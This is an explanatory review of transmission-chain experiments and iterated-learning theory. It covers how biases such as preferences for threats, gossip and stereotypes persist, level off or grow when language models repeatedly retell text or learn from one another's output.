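# Bias amplification in transmission chains of language models

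## What transmission chains are and how models learn from other models

A transmission chain is a sequence of learners or retellers in which each one receives only what the previous one produced, as in the game of telephone. Psychologists have run such chains with human volunteers since the 1930s, and in the last few years researchers have begun to run them with language models. Much of the interest is in bias amplification, where a tendency too weak to notice in a single retelling, such as a slight preference for alarming details, grows as the chain gets longer. Such a tendency may also level off or fade.

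Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. They gave it to a language model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that message and the same instruction, and wrote a message for the next copy. This continued for 100 steps. The researchers had marked 26 details in the story beforehand: names, dates, a sum of money, survey percentages, two quotations, the 6–3 council vote, and a few hedged remarks. At each step they counted how many of these survived, and recorded the message's length and how close its meaning stayed to the original. Over 100 runs of the chain, an average of about nine details survived to the end. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the count levelled off.

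Researchers can also track properties of a text other than which details survive. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps and automatically scored each text for toxicity (the probability that it is rude or disrespectful), positivity, difficulty (roughly, the years of schooling a reader needs) and length. One starting text is an angry message to a former friend who had sneered at the writer's service in Vietnam. When the instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, the final version still ended the friendship, but more politely. When the instruction was to continue the text, the final version was a tender farewell to a friend who had died.

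These set-ups resemble how models are now used outside the laboratory, where one model may draft a report, another condense it, and a third rewrite it for a different audience. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, built a similar production line for short stories, with stages for planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision. Human raters found the stories from all-AI lines more creative than those from all-human lines, but the all-AI stories were also more alike. Perez and colleagues add that as the share of machine-written text online rises, models will increasingly work from text that other models wrote.

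The same goes for training. The web pages that developers collect for a new model contain the output of older ones, and developers also deliberately have models write training examples, because this costs far less than hiring people. In *Iterated Learning*, Smith (2025) calls the likely consequences of training the next models on the output of current ones a pressing question. It becomes more pressing when models help build their successors by writing or grading their training examples. If a small bias grew each time this happened, several rounds could lead to value drift, a lasting change in what the models favour or aim at, away from what their developers intended.

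### From folk tales to artificial languages

The transmission chain method goes back to the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who called it serial reproduction in his 1932 book *Remembering*. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) summarise it in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*. The first participant read a text or looked at a picture and later tried to recall it. Each later participant did the same with the previous participant's attempt. Bartlett's material ranged from Native American folk tales to reports of sporting events. The texts shrank until little but the gist remained. They also moved towards what the participants already knew, as supernatural episodes that made no sense to English readers dropped out or turned into more familiar events. Bartlett concluded that people mostly reconstruct what they remember and seldom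 copy it.

He was interested in a social question as well as in memory. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reprint of the chapter that introduces the method, he explains that many successive people shape the final form a rumour or decorative design takes in a group, and that he designed the experiments to study the combined effect of their changes.

Later researchers made the procedure more systematic. They send the same original down several parallel chains and compare how quickly different kinds of material degrade. If one kind regularly outlasts another, they infer a content bias, a tendency to keep or pass on some kinds of content more than others. Mesoudi and Whiten list several found in human chains by 2008, including one for information about social relationships and one for details that fit gender stereotypes.

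Other researchers have studied what happens when people pass on a skill or a system of rules. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, taught volunteers an "alien" language made of labels for 27 pictures of coloured shapes in motion. Each volunteer saw labels for only about half the pictures, then had to name all of them. The next volunteer learned from about half of those answers. The researchers ran four chains of ten people each.

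Each chain began with 27 random words, one per picture, and by the tenth learner between two and five were left. Forgetting explains only part of this, since the surviving words had become orderly. In one chain *tuge* came to mean anything that moved horizontally and *poi* anything that spiralled, so a learner could correctly name a picture without having seen its label. Copying errors from one learner to the next fell sharply, in some chains to zero. The volunteers thought they were copying the language, not improving it, and did not know that their lessons came from another participant.

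The second experiment in the same work differed only in that the researchers filtered the language before each new lesson. When a word stood for more than one picture, they removed all but one of the pairings. With this filter, the languages kept between 12 and 23 words to the end and developed a different kind of structure, with separate parts of a word for colour, shape and motion. Such a filter is a selection step, meaning any judge, test or rule that determines which outputs the next generation learns from.

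Kirby and colleagues call the general process iterated learning, in which a person learns a behaviour by observing someone who learned it the same way. Each pass is a generation, although some papers on language models say "cycle" or "round". According to Smith's summary of the best-known theoretical result, such chains converge on systems that reflect the learners' own biases. In the mathematical version, these biases are the learners' prior, the weight they give each hypothesis before they see any data.

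### A text, a set of examples, or training data

Language models can pass something on in several ways, and it matters a good deal which one an experiment uses.

In a retelling chain, only the text passes from one step to the next. Perez and colleagues write the rule as text<sub>*i*+1</sub> = LLM(task, text<sub>*i*</sub>), meaning that the language model produces each new text from a fixed instruction and the current text. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, do not change, so anything that accumulates must accumulate in the text. Most of these experiments use the same model and instruction at every step, so a trend along the chain must come from repetition rather than a change of reteller.

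A chain can also pass on a set of examples inside a prompt. The prompt might contain a dozen customer reviews with ratings, followed by new reviews without them. The model has to work out the pattern and supply the missing ratings, which then become the examples in the next prompt. This is closer to what Kirby's volunteers did, because the model must infer a rule from a limited sample. The model's weights still do not change, and the examples stop influencing it once the prompt ends.

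In a training chain, one model's output becomes training data for the next, which changes the next model's weights. A trait passed on this way can show up in answers to questions unrelated to the training examples, and it reaches everyone who uses the new model. Training chains are also the type of chain most like building a new AI model with an older one's help. A retelling experiment can show how a model changes a text, but it gives little evidence of how training on that text would affect a model.

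Two training methods recur in the experiments. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further to imitate example texts, by raising the probability it assigns to each successive word in them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and trains the model to favour the chosen answer. Because the answers in each pair must be marked, DPO always involves a selection step, while SFT involves one only if the experimenter filters the examples.

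Training chains also differ in where each generation begins. With restarted training, every generation starts from the same original model and learns from the latest batch of data. With continued training, each generation starts from the previous generation's weights. A trait can pass to the next generation through the data in both cases, but under continued training it can also pass through weights that earlier rounds have already shifted.

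The last setting is sampling temperature. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, then draws one. A low temperature favours the most likely candidates, and a high one gives unlikely candidates more of a chance. Ghafouri and Ferrara used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while Perez and colleagues used 0.8 in their main runs. Besides adding randomness, a higher temperature can strengthen the pull towards a common end state, known as an attractor. Perez and colleagues found this effect in one small model when chains rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when they continued the text.

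### Growth, persistence, decay and wandering

Suppose each generation of a chain writes 100 stories, and a researcher counts how many contain some stereotype. The counts below are invented, and each row is a separate chain.

| Outcome | Start | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 | Gen. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 20 | 24 | 29 | 35 | 42 | 50 |
| Maintenance | 20 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
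| Decay | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Random wandering | 20 | 25 | 22 | 17 | 21 | 27 |

Amplification means that bias rises over generations beyond its level in the first model or text. Maintenance means it stays near that level, and decay means it falls. Random wandering is harder to identify, because a researcher who compared only the first and last columns would mistake the bottom row for amplification.

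Chance alone can produce a row like that, even if no generation tends to raise or lower the stereotype's share. If a model puts the stereotype into a fifth of its stories on average, a batch of 100 will contain 20 of them, give or take about 4 (one standard deviation). If the next model adopts whatever share it finds in that batch, its own batch will vary around the new figure, so the errors add up. After five generations, the typical distance from the starting point is about 9.

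The remedy is to run many chains in parallel. If the chains only drift at random, they scatter in both directions and their average stays near 20, but amplification raises the average. This is why Ghafouri and Ferrara repeated their chain 100 times, and why Perez and colleagues ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts for every model and instruction.

It also matters whether a score is a share or a count. *Bartlett revisited*, an experiment on human memory for word lists, tracked both the words people had studied and related words that were never on the list. Down the chain, people recalled fewer and fewer of the studied words but about as many related words, so the related words made up a growing share of what they recalled. Similarly, if a story starts with ten threatening and ten neutral details and ends with six and two, the threatening share rises from 50% to 75%, although four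 threatening details have disappeared. Whether to call that amplification depends on whether one cares about the proportion of threatening details that reaches the reader or the number.

Even a real change after one generation does not show that the change compounds. Two chains could both go from a score of 20 to 25 in the first generation. In one, every generation multiplies the score by 1.25, which gives 31, 39, 49 and 61 in the next four. In the other, every generation closes half the remaining distance to 30, which gives 27.5, 28.8, 29.4 and 29.7. An experimenter who stops after the first generation cannot tell the two chains apart.

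One of the earliest experiments of this kind with a language model produced something like the levelling chain. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT summarise a story, then summarise its own summary, and then do so once more. The summaries favoured certain kinds of content, but most of the change came in the first step. After that, the model repeated a broadly stable version, and the researchers note that a single summary would have been enough to reveal the biases. However, the chain had only three steps, and the prompt asked only for a shorter text. The researchers suggest that asking the model to elaborate the story or make it funny might produce more change from step to step.

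Measuring a single step can also miss changes that appear only over many. Perez and colleagues found that the difficulty of a text hardly changed after one pass but changed dramatically over many. In chains where each model took inspiration from the last text, Mistral-7B at first seemed less toxic than Llama3-8B (both are small, freely available models), but after nine generations Llama3-8B's texts were much less toxic. To check this more generally, the researchers compared the spread of scores at each later generation with the spread at generation 1. In most conditions the difference grew as the chain went on, more often under loose instructions than under plain rephrasing. This is good evidence against judging a chain by its first step, but not evidence of amplification as such, since scores can also move away from their first-generation values by falling. Toxicity in these chains quickly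 fell to almost nothing.

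## Why repeated learning can enlarge a learner's bias

A learner in a chain sees only examples from its teacher, not the teacher's beliefs. It has to infer what produced the examples, and where they are ambiguous, it relies on its own expectations. The next learner does the same with the examples this one produces. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) modeled this process mathematically in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They found that the outcome depends on whether each learner chooses a conclusion at random, in proportion to how probable each option is, or always chooses the most probable one.

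### Learners who sample

In the model, each learner chooses among hypotheses about what produced its data. For Griffiths and Kalish a hypothesis is a language and the data are utterances, but the mathematics would be the same for a writing style or a way of grading essays. The learner weighs the hypotheses by Bayes' rule:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

P(*h*) is the learner's prior for hypothesis *h*. The likelihood, P(*d* | *h*), is the probability that someone who holds *h* would produce data *d*. The posterior, P(*h* | *d*), is the probability the learner gives *h* after seeing *d*. P(*d*) is the average likelihood over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. The learner then adopts one hypothesis and produces new data from it. The next learner has the same prior and sees only those data.

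Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to adopt, including memory limits and experience with other material, so a prior need not be innate or conscious. They suggest thinking of it as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting the hypothesis. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) includes in a language model's prior both what the model absorbed from its training text and the instructions in its prompt. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the idea to training chains, treating a model's leanings towards frequent and simple patterns as the prior.

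As a small example of the model, suppose there are only two hypotheses, A and B. A learner who holds A produces the symbol *a* 80% of the time and *b* the rest of the time, and a learner who holds B does the reverse. Every learner has a prior of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and sees two symbols from its teacher.

| Symbols seen | Probability if teacher holds A | Probability if teacher holds B | Posterior for A |
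|---|---|---|---|
| Two *a*'s | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Two *b*'s | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The top row, for instance, is 0.64 × 0.6 / (0.64 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.4) = 0.96. A sample with one symbol of each kind is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the learner's posterior equals its prior.

A learner who samples adopts A with its posterior probability. After two *b*'s, for example, it adopts A 9% of the time. If its teacher holds A, the learner adopts A with probability 0.64 × 0.96 + 0.32 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.09, or about 0.81, and switches to B with probability 0.19. If its teacher holds B, the same sum, weighted by the probabilities of the data under B, gives a 0.285 chance of switching to A. The chain is in balance when as many learners switch one way as the other, which happens when the share holding A is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.19) = 0.60, the prior probability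 of A.

Griffiths and Kalish prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses. If the share of learners holding each hypothesis across many parallel chains equals its prior probability, the data they produce occur exactly as often as the next learners expect from their prior. When those learners sample from their posteriors, the shares stay the same. As long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, no other set of shares is stable in this way, and the chains approach it from any starting point. In the example, the gap between the current share and 0.60 shrinks by almost half with each generation. Larger lessons would slow the approach but would not change the final shares.

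Each chain keeps switching between A and B, however, and 0.60 is the proportion of chains, or of generations in one long chain, that hold A. This result is not always amplification. If all the chains start from B, the share of A rises from zero to 60%, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a growing bias. If they all start from A, the share falls to 60%. In both cases the effect of the starting point fades, and the chains never go beyond the bias that each learner already had.

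People seem to behave roughly this way. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes an experiment in which the first participant saw 20 dots scattered along a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next participant. After nine rounds, the dots lay along a rising line. Chains that began with a random cloud of dots also ended with a rising line, which suggests that the participants shared an expectation that two quantities rise together.

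### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

Now suppose each learner adopts whichever hypothesis has the higher posterior. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, point out that this may seem the more rational policy, since it gives the learner the best chance of ending up with its teacher's language. In the example, the learner now adopts A after two *a*'s or one of each, and B only after two *b*'s. A teacher who holds A produces two *b*'s with probability 0.04, so the chain moves from A to B with that probability. It moves from B to A with probability 0.36, the chance that a teacher who holds B produces at least one *a*. Over many generations, the probability that a learner holds A settles at 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90.

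The learners have the same prior and see the same amount of data as before, but the long-run share of A is now 90% instead of 60%. The difference comes from the middle row of the table, where the learner sees one symbol of each kind. A sampling learner then chooses A six times in ten, while a learner who picks the most probable hypothesis always chooses A, which turns a mild preference into a fixed rule for breaking ties. If all chains start from B, the share holding A changes as follows.

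| Learners | Start | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 5 | Gen. 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Most probable | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The two kinds of learner are hard to tell apart after one generation but differ greatly after ten. Even in the chain where the bias grows more, it levels off, so a bias can grow well beyond the prior without growing indefinitely.

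The strength of the prior hardly matters here. Any prior for A between just over 0.5 and about 0.94 leads to the same choices in all three rows, and so to the same 90%. Griffiths and Kalish found this in their two-language example, and Dowman and colleagues conclude that the outcome often depends on how the prior ranks the hypotheses, not on how much more probable it makes one than another. This makes it risky to infer the strength of a model's bias from where a chain ends. An observer who saw A in 90% of chains could not tell whether the learners initially had a slight preference for A or were nearly certain of it.

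The amount of data affects the bias, but not steadily in one direction. If each learner sees only one symbol, it adopts A after an *a* and B after a *b*, because a single symbol favours one hypothesis by four to one while the prior favours A by only three to two. Switches in both directions then have probability 0.2, and the chain settles at 0.50, so the learners' preference for A has no effect on the outcome. Three symbols also give 0.50, because they can't tie. Four symbols can tie, which leaves the prior to decide, and they give 0.87. Ambiguous evidence enlarges the bias, so giving learners less data does so only if it makes ambiguity more common.

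In richer problems, repeated learning usually enlarges the bias. Dowman and colleagues modelled languages that assign each of four meanings to one of four classes, as a grammar might sort verbs by their endings. A language is completely regular if all four meanings share a class, which is true of four of the 256 possible languages. Under a prior that slightly favoured regularity, these four had a combined probability of about 2%. When learners picked the most probable language, that share rose to 58% with ten examples per learner and 84% with three. With so few examples, a learner often sees none for some meanings and fills them in using its prior.

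### How far the guarantee reaches

Ren and colleagues apply this theory to language models and add a selection step. Their Proposition 1 concerns Bayesian learners who share a prior and always pass on data from the most probable hypothesis that the selection step allows. If the chain runs long enough, every later learner's belief concentrates on a single hypothesis. That hypothesis is a stationary point of the prior, such as a local peak, among the allowed hypotheses. They summarize that the bias in the prior is "guaranteed to be amplified generation-by-generation".

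The proof treats the chain as a version of expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model when some of the data are hidden. The method alternates between estimating the hidden data and refitting the model to them, and no round makes the fit worse. In a transmission chain, the examples take the place of the hidden data, and each learner refits the model by choosing a hypothesis. Because the chain has no outside observations to fit, it can improve only the prior probability of the hypothesis, so it climbs towards a peak of the prior. The selection step sets the prior of every forbidden hypothesis to zero, so the chain climbs towards a peak among the remaining hypotheses.

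The worked example has no selection step and its prior peaks at A, so Proposition 1 implies that all the weight should end up on A. The actual figure is 90% with two symbols per lesson and 50% with one. Ren and colleagues assume that each learner sees enough examples, which lets them ignore random variation between samples and use the average. But large samples create a different problem, because the evidence almost always outweighs the prior. With 20 symbols per lesson, a chain that starts from B stays there for nearly 400 generations on average, and it would never leave if every sample matched its average exactly.

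Ren and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that with very small samples the hypotheses keep varying around the peak without concentrating there, while with very large ones they change slowly and stay close to where they started. A "stationary point" also need not be the highest peak. Griffiths and Kalish had already noted that, with a discrete set of hypotheses, expectation-maximisation can stop at one that is not the best. "Guaranteed" is therefore too strong for the general case. The theory does support the claim that learners who share a bias, always choose the most probable hypothesis and often meet ambiguous evidence will tend to exaggerate the bias.

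The claim about selection has better support. Ren and colleagues simulated Bayesian learners who had to name a circle and a box, each in blue and red. With four possible names, there were 256 possible vocabularies, and the prior favoured those with a short description. The shortest, one name for everything, had a prior probability of about 0.6 and came to dominate when there was no selection step. The researchers then added a game in which a partner had to identify the object from its name, and only successful exchanges counted as further lessons. With this step, vocabularies with separate parts for colour and shape came to dominate, whether the chain had started from arbitrary names or from a single name for everything. This closely matches what Kirby and colleagues saw in human volunteers with and without a filter.

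Even with selection, the prior still influences the chain. If two acceptable hypotheses remain and one is slightly more probable under the prior, the chain may lose the other. Ren and colleagues regard this as a threat to a model's creativity, and suggest either stopping the chain early or adding examples of the less probable hypothesis.

A chain can become uniform even when the learners have no bias. *Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) reviews models in which speakers copy variants they have heard, each with equal probability. With no new variants coming in, chance fluctuations eventually eliminate all but one. For example, if a stereotype starts out in 20% of stories, it ends up in every story in about a fifth of the chains and disappears from the rest. Even complete uniformity in a single chain is therefore weak evidence of bias.

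### Which kind of learner is a language model?

Ren and colleagues' Proposition 2 is meant to connect the theory to real systems. It concerns a model that is given examples written by a copy of itself with the same instructions, and then produces more. According to the proposition, this amounts to picking the most probable hypothesis and generating from it. The argument starts with a Bayesian model's predictions, which are an average over all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. As the number of examples grows, the weight on every hypothesis except the one that produced them goes to zero, so the average reduces to that hypothesis's predictions.

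That argument needs many examples. The teacher's hypothesis then survives, whatever its prior probability, and the chain mostly preserves what it started with. With few examples, the posterior weights stay spread across hypotheses and the model averages over them. Griffiths and Kalish show that if such a learner draws its whole batch of data from this average, the chain of data behaves exactly as it would if the learner sampled one hypothesis from the posterior. The data then come to reflect the prior without exaggerating it. Proposition 2 therefore gives a reason to think of language models as Bayesian learners, but it doesn't establish that they enlarge their biases. Ren and colleagues' experiments with prompted models are better evidence for that, because they show biases growing.

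There is some reason to expect training chains to exaggerate bias. Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, as a search for the most probable hypothesis. But developers usually stop training before a model has fully fitted its data, which Ren and colleagues list as one way practice departs from their assumptions. Real models probably fall somewhere between the two idealised learners, but the theory alone is not enough to determine where.

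### Unequal learners, fresh data and larger lessons

All the results so far assume that every learner has the same prior. That is plausible when a chain consists of copies of one model, but less so when several developers' models learn from each other's text. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) studied chains of learners with different priors in *When extremists win*, using four sets of simulations and an experiment with people. They found that the learners with the strongest biases had a disproportionate influence, and that the chains often did not settle at the average of their members' priors. The outcome could also differ from every individual's prior.

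In the worked example, all learners sample, and each new one is equally likely to have a prior for A of 0.5 or 0.99. The average prior is 0.745, but the chain settles at 0.82. The near-certain learners adopt A most of the time whatever they see, while the neutral ones mostly adopt what their teacher held. So when a neutral learner follows a near-certain one, it tends to pass on that learner's bias.

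Ren and colleagues argue that their conclusions hold even when learners have unequal priors, as long as the priors lean in the same direction. They also report that biases still grew when models from different companies took turns. Navarro and colleagues give no reason to doubt the direction of change in such a case, but their results suggest that the most biased model could largely determine how far the chain moves. Smith still listed the effect of unequal biases as an open question in 2025.

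The model also assumes that each learner's data come only from the previous learner. If the learner instead gets its two symbols from an original speaker of B in a randomly chosen quarter of generations, the long-run share of A drops from 0.60 to 0.47 for sampling learners, and from 0.90 to 0.65 for those who pick the most probable hypothesis. With these outside data, B keeps influencing the chain indefinitely, but in this mixture the learners' bias remains. Navarro and colleagues describe a related result from earlier work, in which languages come to reflect the structure of the world as well as the learners' priors when what people say also depends on events in the world.

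Each learner correctly treats its lesson as evidence of what its teacher holds, but the lesson is weaker evidence of what the first teacher held. After ten generations of sampling, chains that started from A and chains that started from B produce almost the same mix of symbols. A learner who sees two *b*'s at that point and mistakes them for the original speaker's words will be 91% confident that the chain started from B, even though the symbols carry almost no information about where it started. Knowing the history would correct the overconfidence, but the learner would need another source to recover the lost information.

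Chazelle and Wang ask whether a chain could preserve its original content without any outside source. They imagine someone teaching Quenya, one of Tolkien's invented languages, to an English speaker, who then teaches it to another English speaker, and so on. If every lesson is the same size, however large, Quenya eventually disappears, because each generation has a small, fixed chance of getting the language wrong, and over unlimited generations an error becomes certain. If the lessons keep growing, the chance of error shrinks with each generation, and it can shrink fast enough that the total chance of error across all generations stays small.

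The growth required is surprisingly slow. For sampling learners and a finite number *n* of hypotheses, Chazelle and Wang prove that every learner in an endless chain keeps the original hypothesis with probability at least 1 − *ε* if lesson number *t* contains

*m*<sub>*t*</sub> = (4 / *d*²) × ln(*n* *t* / (*ε* *p*))

examples. Here *p* is the prior of the original hypothesis, and *d* measures how different its data look from those of its closest rival, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worked example *d* is 0.6. To preserve B with 95% probability, it is enough to give the first learner 52 symbols, the tenth 77, the hundredth 103 and the thousandth 128. A lower prior or a closer rival raises these numbers.

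If the chain has limited length, lessons need not grow, and 103 symbols per lesson would protect B for a hundred generations. But the example has only two hypotheses, and they are easy to tell apart. When the hypotheses form a continuum, as when learners must pass on an exact number, some rivals are arbitrarily close to the original. For one such case, Chazelle and Wang prove that it is enough for lessons to grow roughly in proportion to *t*, which is much faster than in the two-hypothesis example. They also show that nearly logarithmic growth is enough if each learner chooses its teacher at random from its predecessors. In the training chains of *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, each generation learned from 50,000 passages, far more than a human volunteer ever sees, and this slowed the growth of biases but did not stop it.

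## Which content survives when models retell stories

The theory of iterated learning describes how a bias spreads along a chain, but only experiments can show which biases a language model has. Psychologists had already written stories that bring out content biases in people, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave these stories to ChatGPT. They did not necessarily mean a fault by "bias", since extra attention to threats, for example, may well be useful.

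### Five experiments with ChatGPT

The researchers used the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT with its default settings. In four of the experiments, each chain consisted of three successive summaries, and the prompt allowed ChatGPT to leave things out. They ran five chains per story. They chose so few chains and summaries after trial runs in which ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt varied little and most of the change came in the first step.

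The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. To score a summary, they split the original story into short statements and checked which ones the summary still contained, even if reworded. A third person, who did not know the predictions, scored the summaries again. Agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa (which corrects for agreement by chance) between 0.79 and 0.97.

The table gives the difference in the proportion of statements that ChatGPT kept, averaged over all steps and chains. All five differences are statistically significant.

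| Content ChatGPT kept more of | Compared with | Average advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that go against them | 5.8 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 11.7 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32.1 |
| Threats | Lesser drawbacks and neutral facts | 52.3 |
| Social, negative and biologically counterintuitive content | Other content in the same myths | 7.6 |

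The stereotype story comes from Kashima (2000), *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*. James hopes for a promotion and has invited his boss to dinner, which Sarah has promised to cook. She goes out drinking with friends instead, and James, who has already vacuumed the house, ends up whipping the cream. In Kashima's five-person chains, early retellers sometimes kept more of the details that broke the stereotypes, but by the end the details that fitted them had survived better. ChatGPT favoured the fitting details from its first summary, but the 5.8-point gap amounts to only about one of the story's 19 fitting details.

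For negative events, the researchers used a story from a 2017 experiment by Bebbington and colleagues. It describes a young woman's flight and contains eight pieces of bad news, such as a broken seatbelt, eight of good news, such as a move to business class, and eight ambiguous details. In one ambiguous detail, a young man takes an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. Like the human volunteers, ChatGPT kept more of the bad news and mostly resolved the ambiguous details negatively. But *Cultural dynamics of stereotyping* (Kashima and Kostopoulos, 2004) reports that negative information quickly dropped out when people passed on a story about their own group.

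The social material comes from a 2006 experiment by Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar, who passed four short texts along separate chains of people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield joined the texts into one story, which begins with dry weather and forest fires. A student called Nancy then asks the way to a swimming pool, oversleeps and misses a lecture, and becomes pregnant by her married professor. The human volunteers had remembered the gossip and the ordinary social encounter equally well, but ChatGPT favoured the gossip, which accounts for most of the 32-point advantage. Joining the texts also meant that ChatGPT had to choose which of them to cut, as the volunteers never did. Anyone shortening the whole story would probably cut the details about soil moisture before the pregnancy.

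The threat experiment, based on a 2018 experiment by Blaine and Boyer, used a selection task instead of a summarising prompt. ChatGPT read a consumer report on a running shoe, a hair dye or an acne cream, followed by eight statements about the product. Two described dangers, such as sprained ankles, two described lesser drawbacks, such as a smell, and four were neutral. In the prompt, a friend wanted to buy the product, and ChatGPT had to choose the seven statements he most needed to know. At the next step it had to choose six of those seven, and so on down to three.

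The last experiment used two invented creation myths from Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021). *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* tested how people pass on such stories, and whether a narrator's prestigious accent matters as well as the content. Biologically counterintuitive content breaks everyday expectations about living things, as when the hairs of a father's chin turn into spiders. The 7.6-point advantage pools this content with social and negative content, so it does not show by itself that ChatGPT favoured biologically counterintuitive content.

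### Did the advantages grow?

In the four experiments with summaries, the favoured content was already ahead after the first summary, and later summaries mostly repeated it. The main statistical analysis could not have detected growth in this lead, because it estimates one average gap across all steps. People's retellings seem to stay more inventive than models'. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) describes human retelling as a continuing creative process anchored by emotion.

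In the threat experiment, the gap between the shares of threats and other statements that ChatGPT keeps widens with each step, but only because the instructions demand a shorter list each time. If ChatGPT never dropped a threat, it would have both threats and five of the six other statements left after the first step, a gap of 17 percentage points, and both threats and one other statement left after the fifth, a gap of 83 points. The average gap over the five steps would be 50 points, close to the reported 52, so ChatGPT must have kept the threats almost every time. A model that ranked the eight statements once and then removed them from the bottom up would produce the same trend.

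### Where the preferences come from

Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace the biases to the training text. People have long preferred to record and repeat gossip, threats and stereotypes, and the model learned from some 45 terabytes of their writing. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such methods, similarly takes the result as a sign that the biases found in laboratories also shape culture outside them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the experiments did not examine the training text or compare models trained on different text. Fine-tuning ChatGPT may also have contributed to its biases.

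The instruction to summarise may also contribute to the biases. Acerbi and Stubbersfield doubt that their prompt alone could produce them, but they did not try other wordings. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measures several tendencies of summaries, including changes of sentiment and extra weight on the beginning of the source. Blaine and Boyer shuffled their statements, but the list given to ChatGPT apparently always began with the two threats, so a preference for early items may have helped the threats survive. That preference can't explain the result for Nancy's story, where the affair comes last.

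*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) shows one way to test the effect of wording. It used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pass 20 texts down chains of 15 steps under three different instructions. Its analysis allowed the effect of the instruction to change from step to step. But it measured only how close each message stayed to the original in meaning, not which kinds of content survived.

Some details may also survive because the plot needs them. In Kashima's story, the boss's visit and James's hoped-for promotion both count as stereotype-consistent, and a summary without them would make little sense. Swapping Sarah's and James's names throughout would help test this, because most of the stereotype-consistent details would then go against the stereotype while the plot stayed the same.

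The threat result is the largest of the five, but it is weak evidence of a bias because the prompt asked what a buyer most needs to know, and the risk of a severe allergic reaction is a good answer. The result for negative events is stronger evidence because the flight story has equal numbers of good and bad events spread throughout, and few of them matter to the plot. However, this result comes from only one story and one model.

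No one appears to have repeated the five experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. Acerbi and Stubbersfield presented the original results again in July 2025, and *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) still cites them as the evidence for content biases in chains of models. Acerbi and Stubbersfield's expectation that later models would share most of these biases is still a guess. They reasoned that developers try to remove gender stereotypes but have little reason to treat an interest in gossip as harmful.

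*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment with more varied material, but again an older model. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as "Strictly Factual" or "For Teenagers". After each rewrite, a fresh copy of the model answered ten factual questions about the article. Accuracy fell gradually, which the authors take as a sign that such chains can amplify errors and biases. The measurements support the claim about errors, but they do not show whether the surviving facts were biased in any direction.

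### A hundred retellings by a newer model

The five studies by Ghafouri and Ferrara come closest to an update, although they used different texts. When told to share the important parts, Gemini 3.0 Flash also shortened what it retold, cutting a 195-word story about library renovations to about 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain, and the sum of money usually did too. Quotations, percentages and hedged remarks disappeared faster, with half-lives of one to three steps. But the story names only one city and one sum of money, so this ranking may reflect the article more than a general order among kinds of fact.

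Ghafouri and Ferrara worry that tentative claims will turn into firm ones as the hedges disappear. Their second study only partly supports this. They wrote ten versions of a paragraph on artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely timid to absurdly sure, and scored how assertive each one was from 0 to 10. The timid versions became firmer, but the overconfident ones became milder, and the spread between the versions fell from 4.8 points to 0.6.

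Differences of opinion survived poorly. One text described three views on how organisations should handle personal data and stressed that each involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, an average of 0.9 of the three views remained, and 59% of the texts still mentioned a trade-off. The texts increasingly offered a framework with principles or "pillars" instead of reporting what different people think, although they seldom took a side. The researchers counted a view as present only if at least two of its keywords remained, so a good paraphrase could count as a loss. But a language model's assessments of the whole texts also showed a clear shift from opinions to frameworks.

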